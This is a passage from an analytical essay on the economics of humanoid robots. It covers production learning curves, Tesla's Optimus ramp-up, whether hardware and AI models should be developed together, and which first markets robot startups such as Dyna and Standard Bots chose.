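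By the same formula, a company that had made 1,000 similar robots would pay about 2.5 times as much for parts as one that had made 18,000, or roughly $22,800 per robot. If it had to match the G1's price, it would have about $4,500 per robot left for assembly, research and everything else.

Humanoids are too new to have a well-measured learning rate, so the 20% is an assumption, and the results change a lot with it.

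| Assumed learning rate | Parts cost after a tenfold increase | Cost at 1,000 units, relative to 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,330 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | $4,280 | 2.5 times |
| 30% | $2,740 | 4.4 times |

The calculation also assumes that every part is equally new. Battery cells and camera chips have already had their steepest price falls in other products, and a few hundred thousand humanoids will hardly affect those prices. If only the actuators get cheaper at the 20% rate, and they make up 60% of the cost, a tenfold increase reduces the total to about $6,160. But Unitree has also built tens of thousands of robot dogs with related actuators, so counting only humanoids probably understates its experience.

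A lead of this kind also shrinks as the market grows. If Unitree and the company with 1,000 robots each built another 100,000, their totals would be 118,000 and 101,000, and the smaller company would pay only about 5% more for parts. Because of the learning curve, a newcomer may fail during the expensive early years, but one with rich backers might well get through them.

### How much of the learning leaks out

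The main objection is that a company cannot keep everything it learns. When a gear supplier finds a better way to cut teeth for one robot maker, its other customers benefit too. Engineers change jobs, and anyone can buy a G1 and take it apart. If most of the learning spreads like this, costs fall across the whole industry and the biggest producer gains little advantage.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured how production experience lowered the cost of computer memory chips in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). They used quarterly data on individual companies and seven generations of chips, from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by an average of about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another company making one, so if it had more than three competitors,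 together they learned more from its chip than it did.

If their ratio held in the robot example, each robot built by another maker would give a company a third as much experience as building one itself. The company with 1,000 robots would then have the equivalent of 7,000, and Unitree slightly more than 18,300. The smaller company's costs would fall from 2.5 times Unitree's to about 1.4 times, or to just under 1.2 times if other makers had built another 30,000 robots between them. That is still a real disadvantage, but research or a better choice of customers could make up for it.

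Two of Irwin and Klenow's other results count against SemiAnalysis's argument. Learning spread as easily between countries as within them, which suggests that a company need not be in the same city, or even the same country, to benefit. Experience with one generation of chips also usually helped little with the next, so a lead in today's humanoids might not carry over to a redesigned one. But these results are for memory chips, and robots may differ. Unitree's experience with robot dogs does seem to have helped with its humanoids, and robot makers share so many suppliers that learning may spread between them faster than it did between chipmakers.

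Unitree told investors that it intends to do more work in-house, including gear-tooth design, materials testing and precision machining. AgiBot and UBTech rely more on outside manufacturers, although both are bringing motors and gearboxes under closer control. AgiBot has also licensed its technology for $4 million to Minth Group, which will make AgiBot's robots in Serbia. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard this as giving up the improvements that come with manufacturing experience. Yet AgiBot shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first three quarters of 2026, so a company can lead in volume, at least for now, without doing most of its own manufacturing.

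### Factories outside China

Tesla has the largest manufacturing plans of any Western humanoid maker. In October 2026 it announced it had begun building Optimus on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, where it used to make the Model S and Model X. The target is 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. Elon Musk said reaching this target would take at least a year and possibly longer, as Lambert reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, so the end of 2027 is optimistic. In December he again expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla is also preparing a Texas plant with a long-term design capacity of 10 million robots a year. That is about five times the number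 of cars Tesla now delivers.

Musk said that Tesla had installed most of the million-a-year line in Fremont, but in its second-quarter report Tesla listed both Optimus lines as under construction and warned that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate. In its third-quarter report, Tesla still left the Optimus capacity blank and gave no output figure, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

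The best available figures for actual output came from The Information, as Lambert described in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, before it announced the start of production. Managers wanted the line to be able to make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, still only a twentieth of the eventual target.

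Tesla's rate of several hundred robots a week is already comparable with that of the Chinese leaders. Based on shipment estimates for the first half of 2026, Unitree averaged 200 to 300 humanoids a week and AgiBot about 370. But Tesla sells none of its robots. It uses most of them for testing, training and data collection, and the few at work in its factories do specifically programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla can build robots about as fast as the market leaders without having a product to sell, which counts against the view that production capacity is holding companies back today.

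Going from hundreds of robots a week to 20,000 will be a different kind of problem. An Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so building 20,000 a week would take some 200 million parts, and the scarcest part would limit the whole line. Lambert reported fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that could not maintain quality at volume. Tesla's past forecasts are another reason for doubt. Musk predicted about 10,000 Optimus robots for 2025, and Tesla missed the target entirely, according to Electrek. In January 2026, he warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow" before eventually becoming very fast, Fortune reported.

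Figure and 1X have much smaller plans. In March 2025, Figure announced that the first production line at BotQ, its California plant, would be able to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. 1X, which makes a household humanoid called NEO in Hayward, California, was aiming for about 10,000 in 2026. Shipments have been far lower. Neither company was among the five largest suppliers in the third quarter of 2026, when the fifth had 5% of the market, so each must have shipped fewer than about 800 robots that quarter. Figure's line would make 3,000 a quarter at full capacity.

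Musk does not expect to deliver Optimus to outside customers until around the end of 2027. He cited the hands, the risk that a robot wears out after a month of use, and AI that cannot yet handle enough different tasks. Better manufacturing could help with the hands and durability, but not with the AI. In the meantime, Tesla plans to collect the training data it lacks by having 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots practise tasks.

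## The case that hardware integration decides

Tesla has to fix Optimus's hands and its AI at the same time. Supporters of integration think it helps that one company is doing both, because a robot's body and AI model depend on each other so closely that two companies working to a fixed specification would build a worse robot.

The argument for integration is about the link between a robot's body and the model that controls it, wherever the parts come from. Genesis AI trains its own models but has used hands from a Chinese manufacturer. Unitree makes its own motors and gearboxes, which lowers its costs, but research customers often write their own software for its robots.

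### How the body changes what a model must learn

A model that learns from recordings of one robot also learns how that robot's body behaves. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) groups the differences between robot hands into five kinds: their shape and joints, what each command means, what their cameras and touch sensors pick up, mechanical behaviour such as friction, and timing.

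Friction matters a great deal in the fingers. Some hands have a small motor at each joint, so a given command produces nearly the same movement every time. Others have motors in the forearm that pull the fingers with tendons. This keeps the hand light, but tendons rub, stretch and go slack, so the same command can bend a finger by different amounts. The model has to learn this variation, or engineers have to correct for it separately. In one experiment that Pei describes, software that predicted the tendon forces improved fingertip tracking by 50%. Tesla seems to have accepted the trade-off, since analyses of its patents suggest that the latest Optimus hand uses 25 actuators in the forearm.

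Delay causes a different kind of error. If the camera, model and motors together take a tenth of a second to respond, a hand moving at 50 cm a second will by then be 5 cm past where the camera recorded it. A model can learn to allow for this, but its movements will then be inaccurate on a robot with a different delay.

A robot's cameras also affect how well its model performs, as the wrist camera did in Xu and colleagues' peg-in-hole simulations. According to Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, a package-sorting robot worked 60% faster when its model combined views from two cameras to judge depth.

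A hand's design even affects which data a company can use. Pei cites a finding that a more human-like robot gains more from the same recordings of people, which are much cheaper to collect than teleoperation data. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures before designing its hand. It found that hands with 17 to 21 independently driven joints gripped objects securely 15 to 38% more often than simpler ones, and that going beyond 23 added little. The study was Xiaomi's own, but it shows how a company can fit a hand to the work it expects its model to do.

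If a robot keeps dropping plastic bags, an integrated firm can put softer pads on the fingertips, add a touch sensor, record more demonstrations or slow the arm down, whichever is cheapest. A model lab can hardly replace the fingertips on thousands of robots that belong to its customers, so it has to train its model to work with the existing ones. A company that makes only the body can change the pads but not the model.

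When a firm redesigns a robot's hand, recordings from the old hand may be less useful for the new one. An integrated firm that changes its robot every year therefore has to move skills between bodies too. Figure found that even small variations in sensors and joints between robots of the same design could affect performance, so it trained a model to work out the position of each robot's hands from that robot's cameras. A controller trained on one robot's data then worked about as well on several others. A model lab could use the same software approach.

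### Figure's break with OpenAI

Figure announced $675 million of funding and a partnership with OpenAI in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). It ended the partnership a year later. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, said that solving robot AI at scale required vertical integration, meaning Figure had to develop the AI itself. "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware," he said (The Decoder, *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI partnership*, 2025).

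Adcock also argued that large language models were becoming a commodity and were now "the smallest piece of the puzzle" (TweakTown, *US startup reports 'major breakthrough' in robot intelligence*). Companies normally buy commodities and make what is special themselves, so this reason to stop buying OpenAI's models is consistent with his other reason only if he meant two kinds of AI. OpenAI's models handled vision and speech, while Figure considered the AI that controls movement essential. The break is therefore weak evidence about whether Figure could have bought a good movement model from a specialist such as Physical Intelligence.

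Figure introduced Helix, its own vision-language-action model, later that month. In October 2025 it presented Figure 03, a humanoid with sensors and hands that Figure describes as "purpose-built" for Helix. Cameras in the palms give the model a view in confined spaces where the arms might block the view from the head, and the fingertips can detect a force of three grams, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). These are sensible examples of designing hardware and model together, but to measure their value, Figure would have to compare Helix on Figure 03 with Helix on a good general-purpose body, or with a rival's model on Figure 03.

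Figure's integration also has limits. Its previous robot, Figure 02, relied on Nvidia for the chips used to train its models, the simulation software and the computer inside the robot, according to Nvidia's *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot*. Figure evidently thinks it can buy computing without losing much, even though it can't buy the model.

### Other ways to divide the work

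Tesla does more of the work itself than Figure does. It designs Optimus, the AI and the main computer chip, and it tests the robots in its own factories. When a robot fails, the people who use, train and build it all work for Tesla. 1X is just as integrated, but its NEO robot works in customers' homes, where 1X has less control over the surroundings.

Boston Dynamics has divided the work on its humanoid robot, Atlas, between companies. In January 2026, it announced that it would use Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models and that both companies would carry out joint research (Boston Dynamics, 2026). Alberto Rodriguez, who leads work on Atlas's behaviour, said "we knew we needed a partner" to develop the models. Hyundai, the majority shareholder, provides the factories. Data from the factories go to a training centre, where Atlas practises tasks before doing them on a production line, according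 to The Robot Report. The centre had opened by late September, and Boston Dynamics plans to deploy 25,000 Atlas robots, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics vise un déploiement de 25 000 Atlas* (2026).

Boston Dynamics' partnership with Google DeepMind is closer to integration than to licensing a model. Boston Dynamics committed all its Atlas robots for 2026 to Hyundai's training centre and DeepMind, so DeepMind's researchers can work with the real machine. DeepMind also taught one of its models to read gauges after discovering the need through its work with Boston Dynamics, Google DeepMind (2026) reported. Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 and later sold it to SoftBank, which sold it to Hyundai in 2021, according to WBUR (2026). Google now has access to the robots without having to pay for a robot maker.

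Neither DeepMind nor Boston Dynamics depends entirely on the other. DeepMind also works with the robot makers Apptronik and Agile Robots. Boston Dynamics has other research partners, and Hyundai expanded its work with Nvidia on Atlas in June (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas*). In October, Boston Dynamics made Rohit Prasad, Amazon's former head scientist for AI, its chief executive (Pearl, 2026, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*). His appointment would fit a plan to develop more AI in-house, but it doesn't prove there is one. If Atlas becomes reliable in Hyundai's factories before Optimus does in Tesla's, that will be good evidence that close partners can do what supporters of integration expect only a single company to do.

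### One model for many bodies

Physical Intelligence, Skild and Nvidia want to separate software from hardware more thoroughly, with one model running on many bodies and hardware companies making the specialized machines that Levine imagines. Each company could then improve its own product without waiting for the others, and data from every robot could help train the model.

A model that controls different robot bodies has to adjust to each one, which is hard even with two similar arms. The Piper and Piper-X arms have different joint structures but identical cameras, and they report the same number of joint positions. Images and joint positions alone therefore don't directly show which arm the model is controlling. The model in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) also receives a description of the arm's joints and how they connect.

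Another approach is to give commands that describe how the gripper should move. "Move two centimetres forward" means the same thing for any arm, and each robot's software can work out how to turn the joints. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 uses commands relative to the gripper's position, according to *WLA³* (2026). But Ai and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from gripper commands with Physical Intelligence's earlier models, and their transfer tests of π0.7 used joint commands. The companies that want a common interface have not yet agreed on one.

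A higher-level interface already works for simpler jobs. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can direct Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, to fetch a snack by calling Spot's existing functions for walking and moving its arm, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. Boston Dynamics' software handles balance and the joints, but the model can use only the skills that the robot maker has provided.

### The work that remains on each new robot

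*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys what engineers still have to do when they put a shared model on a new robot. It defines the embodiment gap as the difference between what robots can share and what one robot needs to act. Engineers often have to connect the model's plans to skills the robot has, calibrate its cameras, and check that each command produces the intended movement. They also have to make sure the robot applies the right force, corrects itself when something slips, and stops safely and recovers when a task goes wrong.

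A common command format only partly solves this. The same command to move the gripper slightly forward may make one robot press harder than another, because their controllers respond differently. The difference may not matter when picking up a toy, but it can make a robot fail to insert a plug. Describing the robot's joints to the model doesn't solve the problem either, because the description doesn't include how much the fingertips will slip.

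Three of the researchers sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by where most of the work remained. They put none under safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues stress that this is because safety and recovery have not become a central subject of research on robot foundation models, not because anyone has solved the problem. The sorting is rough, since all three agreed on only 10 of the 21.

Their finding about missing information is firmer. They examined nine groups of methods more closely, and for seven of them they could not find out how often people intervened or how often the robot had to recover. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a high success rate came from a robot that worked alone or from one that engineers adjusted and reset all day. The methods also used very different amounts of data from the new robot. One used 1 to 50 demonstrations, and another used 100 to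 1,000.

### How well skills move between bodies

Early results on sharing data between robots were mixed. In 2023, Google and its partners trained a model called RT-1-X on data from many types of robot. It beat the original methods in four of five settings where data were scarce. Where data were plentiful, it did not beat a model trained for the particular robot, according to *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026). If that pattern holds, shared models will help newcomers most, and a firm with a large dataset from its own robot will have less reason to buy a shared model.

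More recent models do much better. The results below come from Ai and colleagues, *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) and *SkelWAM* (2026). In all three tests, the model had no demonstrations of the task on the new robot.

| System and task | Change of body | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, folding shirts | Small two-armed robot to a larger, heavier one | 80% |
| Robo-Harness K1, simulated handling tasks | Three different arms with the same gripper | 90%, 89% and 86% |
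| SkelWAM, varied handling tasks | Ten different robots | 43% on average; best rival 7% |

The shirt test is the most impressive because it used real robots and soft cloth. Physical Intelligence also asked ten of its most experienced teleoperators to fold shirts with the larger robot, which they had never used for this task. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the model. The model also adapted the movements in its training data to the larger robot. On the small robot, people often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the larger one the model gripped it from above, which suited those arms better.

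However, π0.7 had already learned other tasks on the larger robot. The test shows that it can transfer a skill to a robot it has already been trained on, which is easier than learning to control a new one. The people it was compared with were also attempting the task on that robot for the first time. A comparison with a model trained to fold shirts on the larger robot would show more directly how much performance was lost in the transfer.

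The Robo-Harness K1 result is less general than its scores suggest. It used an unchanged Gemini model, but engineers adapted the sensing and control software for each arm. All three arms succeeded every time at the three tasks with cubes. They differed only in fitting a nut, where success fell from 60% to 55% and then 45%. With 20 attempts per arm, that difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if precise contact is the hardest to transfer. SkelWAM's average is a better guide to how much performance a model may lose on unfamiliar bodies, although most of its tests were probably in simulation.

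A little data from the new robot may close much of the gap. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's small on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. That is far less work than designing a robot. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* went further and described a model for "any type of robot". But customers will also need evidence that an adapted model can work reliably all day, which quick adaptation doesn't show.

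### When standard interfaces take over

In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), the business scholars Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor proposed a general theory of when integration gives companies an advantage. While products fall short of what customers need, companies compete mainly on performance. Standard interfaces between parts then hold engineers back, because they cannot change both sides to get a better result. Once products are good enough, customers won't pay much for extra performance and care more about price, speed and choice. Specialists can then outdo integrated firms by improving one part at a time.

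Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explained the advantage of specialists mathematically in *Design Rules* (2000). Suppose that several companies each design a robot, and that the quality of their bodies and models varies at random. Someone who has to buy a complete robot may get an excellent body with a mediocre model. With a standard interface, the buyer can combine the best body with the best model. If the parts vary independently and by similar amounts, and companies try the same number of designs for each, then

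expected gain with *j* parts = √*j* × expected gain with one complete design

Splitting the robot into body and model therefore increases the expected gain from trying new designs by about 41%, and splitting it into four parts doubles the expected gain. But the formula assumes that a good body works equally well with any model. The embodiment gap measures how far this assumption is from true. Standard interfaces will produce better robots only when the gain from mixing parts exceeds the loss from poor fit.

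Christensen and Raynor's theory favours integrated firms when products fall well short of what most customers need, as today's robots do, but only where integration would fix the shortfall. If robots fail mainly because their models misinterpret the task, a lab needs close control of its data and training but can use ordinary arms, like Physical Intelligence's $3,000 ones. If they fail mainly because fingers slip, joints wear out or commands arrive late, a firm needs to develop the body and model together. Published records of why robots fail would help to settle which case applies, but they are rare.

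The clearest sign that robotics had passed the turning point would be that customers could replace a robot's model with a competitor's and see no increase in failures. Makers of robot bodies would also be able to publish figures for delay, joint play and grip force that let a model lab predict how well its model would work on a body before trying it. When a robot dropped something, the buyer could tell which supplier was responsible. Customers would also start choosing cheaper robots over more capable ones because both could do the job.

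Robotics has not reached that point. Physical Intelligence's trial service comes close to a standard product, but the company still has to adapt its model for each customer.

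## The case that the choice of first market decides

Adapting a robot to one customer's job is much easier than making it good at every job. People who put the choice of market first therefore argue that a company should start with a task its robot can already do well enough that someone will pay for it, then use the money and experience to take on a slightly harder one. A company that waits until its robot is fully general may run out of money before it has anything to sell.

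York Yang and Evan Beard made this argument in 2026, and both run companies that depend on it being right. Yang co-founded Dyna Robotics, a Californian company whose robots fold towels and napkins. Beard is chief executive of Standard Bots, which makes robot arms, mostly for factories.

### Yang on the robotics bubble

Dyna Robotics shared Yang's essay, "What 10 months in production taught us about the robotics 'bubble'", on 4 May. Yang begins by noting that robotics companies raised more than $18 billion between 2022 and 2025, with the annual total tripling. He expects the technology to work eventually, but later than investors have assumed. His test for a bubble, quoted in This Week in Robotic Learning, is whether today's robots can produce meaningful commercial value in a reasonable time, and whether that value rises in step with technical progress. He thinks large parts of the industry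 fail this test.

RoboHorizon's *The Robotics Bubble Isn't Demos, It's the Deployment Nightmare* reports that Musk admitted in January 2026 that effectively no Optimus robots were doing useful work in Tesla's factories. It also reports that Unitree's prospectus attributed 73.6% of revenue to research and education and 9% to industry, where most of the robots greeted visitors or gave tours. Manufacturing tasks accounted for about $2 million of revenue.

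Yang warns against comparing robots with self-driving cars, because people want a car even if it can't drive itself. A car maker can therefore sell the car now and improve the software later. Yang describes a humanoid without intelligence as "a 60-pound machine with 28 degrees of freedom and no purpose". Unitree makes a profit selling such machines to researchers and entertainers, so the description goes too far, but it is fair about factories and laundries, where a robot that can't do the job soon stands unused.

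Yang therefore thinks that to hold a lasting position in a market, a company must not only deliver robots but also have the people and software to assess each site, define the task, record data, fix faults remotely and send out updates. He would judge a company by whether each deployment goes faster than the last. If it doesn't, the company has built only "inventory and PR". This is a good test because outsiders could apply it to any robot company, including Dyna, if they knew how long each installation took.

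### Beard's small steps

*Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026) arranges jobs by how much they vary, from an arm repeating a fixed movement to a fast-food worker switching between burgers, fries, the till and cleaning. Most paid work lies somewhere in between, and Beard sees no threshold a robot must cross to become useful. Fanuc, the Japanese maker of robot arms, already earns about $6 billion a year, mostly from the least varied jobs.

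The more variation a robot can handle, the more jobs it can do. Programmed arms need every screw in an exact position. Standard Bots' arms can wiggle the screwdriver until they sense it drop into the slot, so they can do many assembly jobs that would otherwise need expensive fixtures. The company then trains its model further on the details of each job.

The obvious difficulty is reliability. Oliver Hsu, an investor, explains in a16z's *The physical AI deployment gap* that a success rate of 95% is excellent in research but unworkable in most factories, which typically need more than 99.9%. The calculation is

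failures per day = attempts per day × (1 − success rate)

so a robot that makes 1,000 attempts a day fails 50 times at 95% and once at 99.9%. The average can also hide a worse problem. A robot might succeed almost every time in familiar conditions and fail half the time in the 10% of cases that differ from its training.

Beard thinks a 95% success rate is enough to start with if someone at Standard Bots can take control remotely and finish the job. The customer gets a working service while the company records the situations its model cannot handle. He says failures then fall almost to zero within weeks.

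By January 2026, Standard Bots had placed more than 300 robots with customers, including NASA and Lockheed Martin, and had annualized revenue of $24 million. Beard says the gross profit from a new customer covers the cost of winning that customer within 60 days. If so, the company can expand without waiting for investors. But the figures don't separate jobs that need AI from those that any good programmed arm could do, so they are better evidence that Standard Bots has a business than that small steps lead to a general robot.

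Even if he is wrong and several labs solve general robot intelligence, Beard expects the company with the customers to win, because it could buy its model from whichever lab charged least. That would work only if good models were plentiful.

### Where the robots go

Most humanoids do not go to factories or warehouses. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) gives the split for the first half of 2026. The robot counts below are rough and based on a total of 22,000.

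| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Guiding visitors and retail | About 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Some of the demand in the largest group comes from the robotics industry itself. Leju, for example, supplies centres where people use humanoids to record training data. But parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

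Public places are a market where a robot's faults do less harm than in a factory. A guide robot that stops for a minute inconveniences a few visitors, while a robot that stops on an assembly line may hold up everyone after it. Speed also matters less. A humanoid that began making ice cream at a 24-hour Dairy Queen in Shanghai in September takes about twice as long as a person for each order, according to Yicai Global's *DQ Deploys Robot at 24-Hour Shop on Shanghai's Nanjing West Road* (2026).

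Companies have chosen very different first markets. In November 2025, Figure and Agility, another American humanoid maker, published totals for their first commercial jobs. The other entries draw on 杨, Dyna, and McCormick and Beard.

| Company | Early market | Task | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility | Warehouses | Moving plastic crates, called totes | Over 100,000 totes at one site in Georgia |
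| Figure | BMW's plant in South Carolina | Loading sheet metal for welding | Over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours |
| UBTech | Car and electronics factories | Factory work with its Walker S robots | 2026 shipment forecast raised from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000 |
| 1X | Homes | Household chores | Staff take over remotely when NEO cannot do a task |
| Dyna | Laundries, hotels and restaurants | Folding towels and napkins | Over 200,000 towels in three months at one laundry |
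| Unitree | Research laboratories | A machine for experiments | Over 7,000 humanoids shipped in half a year |
| AgiBot | Entertainment, guiding and research | Performances and tours | About 9,700 shipped in half a year, some now on production lines |

The companies with the most difficult jobs have the fewest robots at work. Figure's total works out at one part every 50 seconds. This shows that a humanoid can keep up a repetitive factory job for months, but a programmed arm can load sheet metal too. Beard thinks Figure has since shifted its attention to homes because factory managers saw no return on humanoids. Beard competes for the same customers, so BMW's decisions about further orders would be better evidence than his opinion.

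UBTech's higher forecast is a sign of demand, but it doesn't show how well the robots work. Galbot, another Chinese maker, started with pharmacies and has since passed an acceptance test on a production line at the battery maker CATL. AgiBot's wheeled robots now work on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts. These moves from easy places to harder ones fit the argument, but both companies developed models and machines specifically for industrial work, so the earlier markets may have supplied money more than skill.

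### Dyna's towels and napkins

Dyna chose cheap hardware and a narrow task. Its first product was a pair of stationary arms that would cost tens of thousands of dollars, when some startups' robots cost hundreds of thousands, Fortune (2025) reported. In an early test, the arms folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and at 60% of human speed, according to *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025). That is about one napkin every 100 seconds. If the 60% figure is right, a person would need a full minute per napkin, which seems slow even with four folds.

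Dyna's robots have improved, and were folding nearly 1,600 napkins a day before the company began a wider rollout at the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung in August 2026 (Faisal, *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation*, 2026). They still had trouble with clothes in January 2026, when a reporter at the CES trade show watched one make up to five attempts to catch the corner of a garment (heise, *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself*, 2026).

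A specialized machine can be much faster than a general-purpose robot. FANUC reports that a system using its ordinary arms prepares up to 700 towels an hour for a folding machine at one German laundry. At that rate, it could handle 200,000 towels in 12 days of continuous work, while Dyna's robots took three months to handle that many at a laundry in Sacramento. The German system does less of the job, because it only feeds towels to another machine, but a large laundry with enough towels may still prefer it. Dyna's best customers are probably smaller businesses, or those that want one robot for several jobs.

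Dyna is now trying to offer the second of these. In October, it previewed Taku, a robot that it says can fold towels, load washers, chop vegetables and stock shelves (ABC News, *Meet Taku*, 2026). Whether customers use Taku for all those jobs will be a fairer test of Yang's strategy than the number of towels folded.

### Do the skills carry over?

In April 2025, Yang said early results showed that "mastery of one skill is highly transferable to new skills" (RoboticsTomorrow, 2025). If he is right, a laundry is a good place to start building a general robot.

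itcanthink's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that most deployments teach much less than this. To satisfy a customer, a robot needs a high success rate. The easiest way to achieve that is to control the conditions, with the same table, lighting and kind of towel every day. But once conditions hardly vary, the robot rarely meets anything that would help it with a different job.

A rough count shows how little of the world such a robot sees. Describing the pose of a wheeled robot with two arms takes about 18 numbers, and each loose object adds six, three for its position and three for its orientation. If each number can have ten values, then

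possible arrangements = 10^(18 + 6 × number of objects)

With five objects, this gives 10^48 arrangements. Most are useless or nearly identical, so a robot doesn't have to learn them one by one. But a folding station covers only a tiny fraction of the useful ones.

As robots improve, they also produce fewer of the failure recordings that Beard values most. At 1,000 attempts a day, raising the success rate from 95% to 99.9% cuts daily failures from 50 to one. Standard Bots would then need 50 times as many robots on that job to collect the same number of failures. Xiaomi took about four months to raise the success rate for fitting a nut from 90.2% to 98%, and the remaining failures will be harder to collect.

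Beard's answer is to move on to the next job. He regards screwdriving, grasping and force control as skills shared across jobs, which improve with every new use. This is plausible for a company that serves hundreds of factories, each with slightly different work, but less convincing for one that puts thousands of identical robots in identical laundries.

Dyna's own research offers some evidence. Its second model, DYNA-2, was trained on more than a million hours of video that people recorded from their own viewpoint, before any training on robot data. Dyna Robotics (2026) compared it with DYNA-1, the model already used in hotels, restaurants and laundries. At a new customer's site, with no training there, 87% of DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's.

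The older model's experience evidently did not prepare it very well for the new site. The large improvement came with a different architecture and videos of people, not with more deployments. More video helped in other tests too. On 14 tasks, after some further training on robot data, the overall score rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 53% with a million, according to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. Beard had argued that such video was useful but no substitute for data from the robot itself. Most new tasks do still require some robot data, but Dyna needed only a few hours of it.

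Customers may also have taught Dyna what to measure. In another comparison, both models completed 99.9% of tasks, but DYNA-2's work passed the customer's quality check about one and a half times as often. A laboratory that counted only completed folds would have missed the difference. A first market can help a company in this way even if it doesn't provide much of the data needed to improve.

Homes are the main exception to itcanthink's argument, since every kitchen is different and people keep moving things. When 1X's staff take over from NEO, they record a solution to a problem that the company might never have thought of. But homes are also a demanding first market. Beard would not want a humanoid in his own home until it could stay upright and avoid hurting anyone while eight-year-olds tried to trip it.

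### When a niche becomes a trap

A company can also succeed in its first market and remain small if the market itself is small. A farm asked Standard Bots for a robot to take cows' temperatures with a rectal thermometer. The robot would need a flexible gripper and a camera pointed at the cow's face, so that the arm could slow down if the cow seemed uncomfortable. Beard tells the story to show that customers think of uses for robots that engineers wouldn't, and he estimates that farms could use about a thousand robots for this task.

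The cow thermometer could equally well illustrate the danger of starting in a market far from larger ones. A model that reads cows' faces will not help in a car plant, and the engineers who develop it can't work on anything else in the meantime, while AgiBot ships a thousand humanoids in less than three weeks. A good first market therefore needs to be close to other, larger ones. Folding towels may lead to other work in hotels, and moving totes to other work in warehouses, more readily than the cow thermometer would lead to another market.

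Even within one market, growth is hard. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. For example, one of Beard's remote operators may be able to help 50 robots that seldom fail, but a company that grows faster than its robots improve will have to keep hiring operators.

### How long a company can wait

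This Week in Robotic Learning agrees that paid deployment is a viable approach, and perhaps the only one, but defends companies that do research first. Nobody yet knows which shape of robot is best or whether one company should develop both hardware and software. A company that commits to a market has to guess, and may have to rebuild its product if it guesses wrong.

A lab can make rapid progress without many customers. Generalist's average success rate on a set of dexterous tasks rose from 64% with GEN-0 to 99% with GEN-1, according to the investment firm Activant. Hsu thinks a company could succeed either by starting with narrow deployments and gradually widening them, or by first building a general model that other companies adapt to particular jobs.

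How long a company can afford to wait depends on its cash:

months left = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly gross profit)

Suppose a startup has $120 million, the amount Dyna raised in September 2025, and spends $5 million a month. It can last 24 months. Customers who bring in a gross profit of $1 million a month would extend that to 30. A company with $1 billion that spends $20 million a month can last 50 months, and the same customers would add less than three. The smaller company therefore has a strong reason to sell early, while the larger one might reasonably decide that customers are a distraction. If support costs more than customers pay, selling early leaves either company with less time.

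The investment firm Innovation Endeavors warns that a startup may have only 18 months between funding rounds to reach its targets, so a six-month delay in one shipment of parts could use up a third of that time. Good engineering doesn't remove the risk. K-Scale Labs built a humanoid that walked, a former executive recalled in The Robot Report, but the company shut down in late 2025.

For now, investors are willing to fund robotics companies before they have many sales. *Robots* (Nayler and Vickery, 2026) reports that Figure had shipped only about 150 robots when it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. Physical Intelligence was discussing a valuation of $20 billion without any revenue, while Dyna, which has paying customers, was discussing $3 billion in December. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) reports that Chinese companies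 developing AI for robots raised 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. The choice of first market matters less while money is this easy to raise. If investors lose patience, companies like Standard Bots and Dyna will have an advantage that today's valuations don't reflect.

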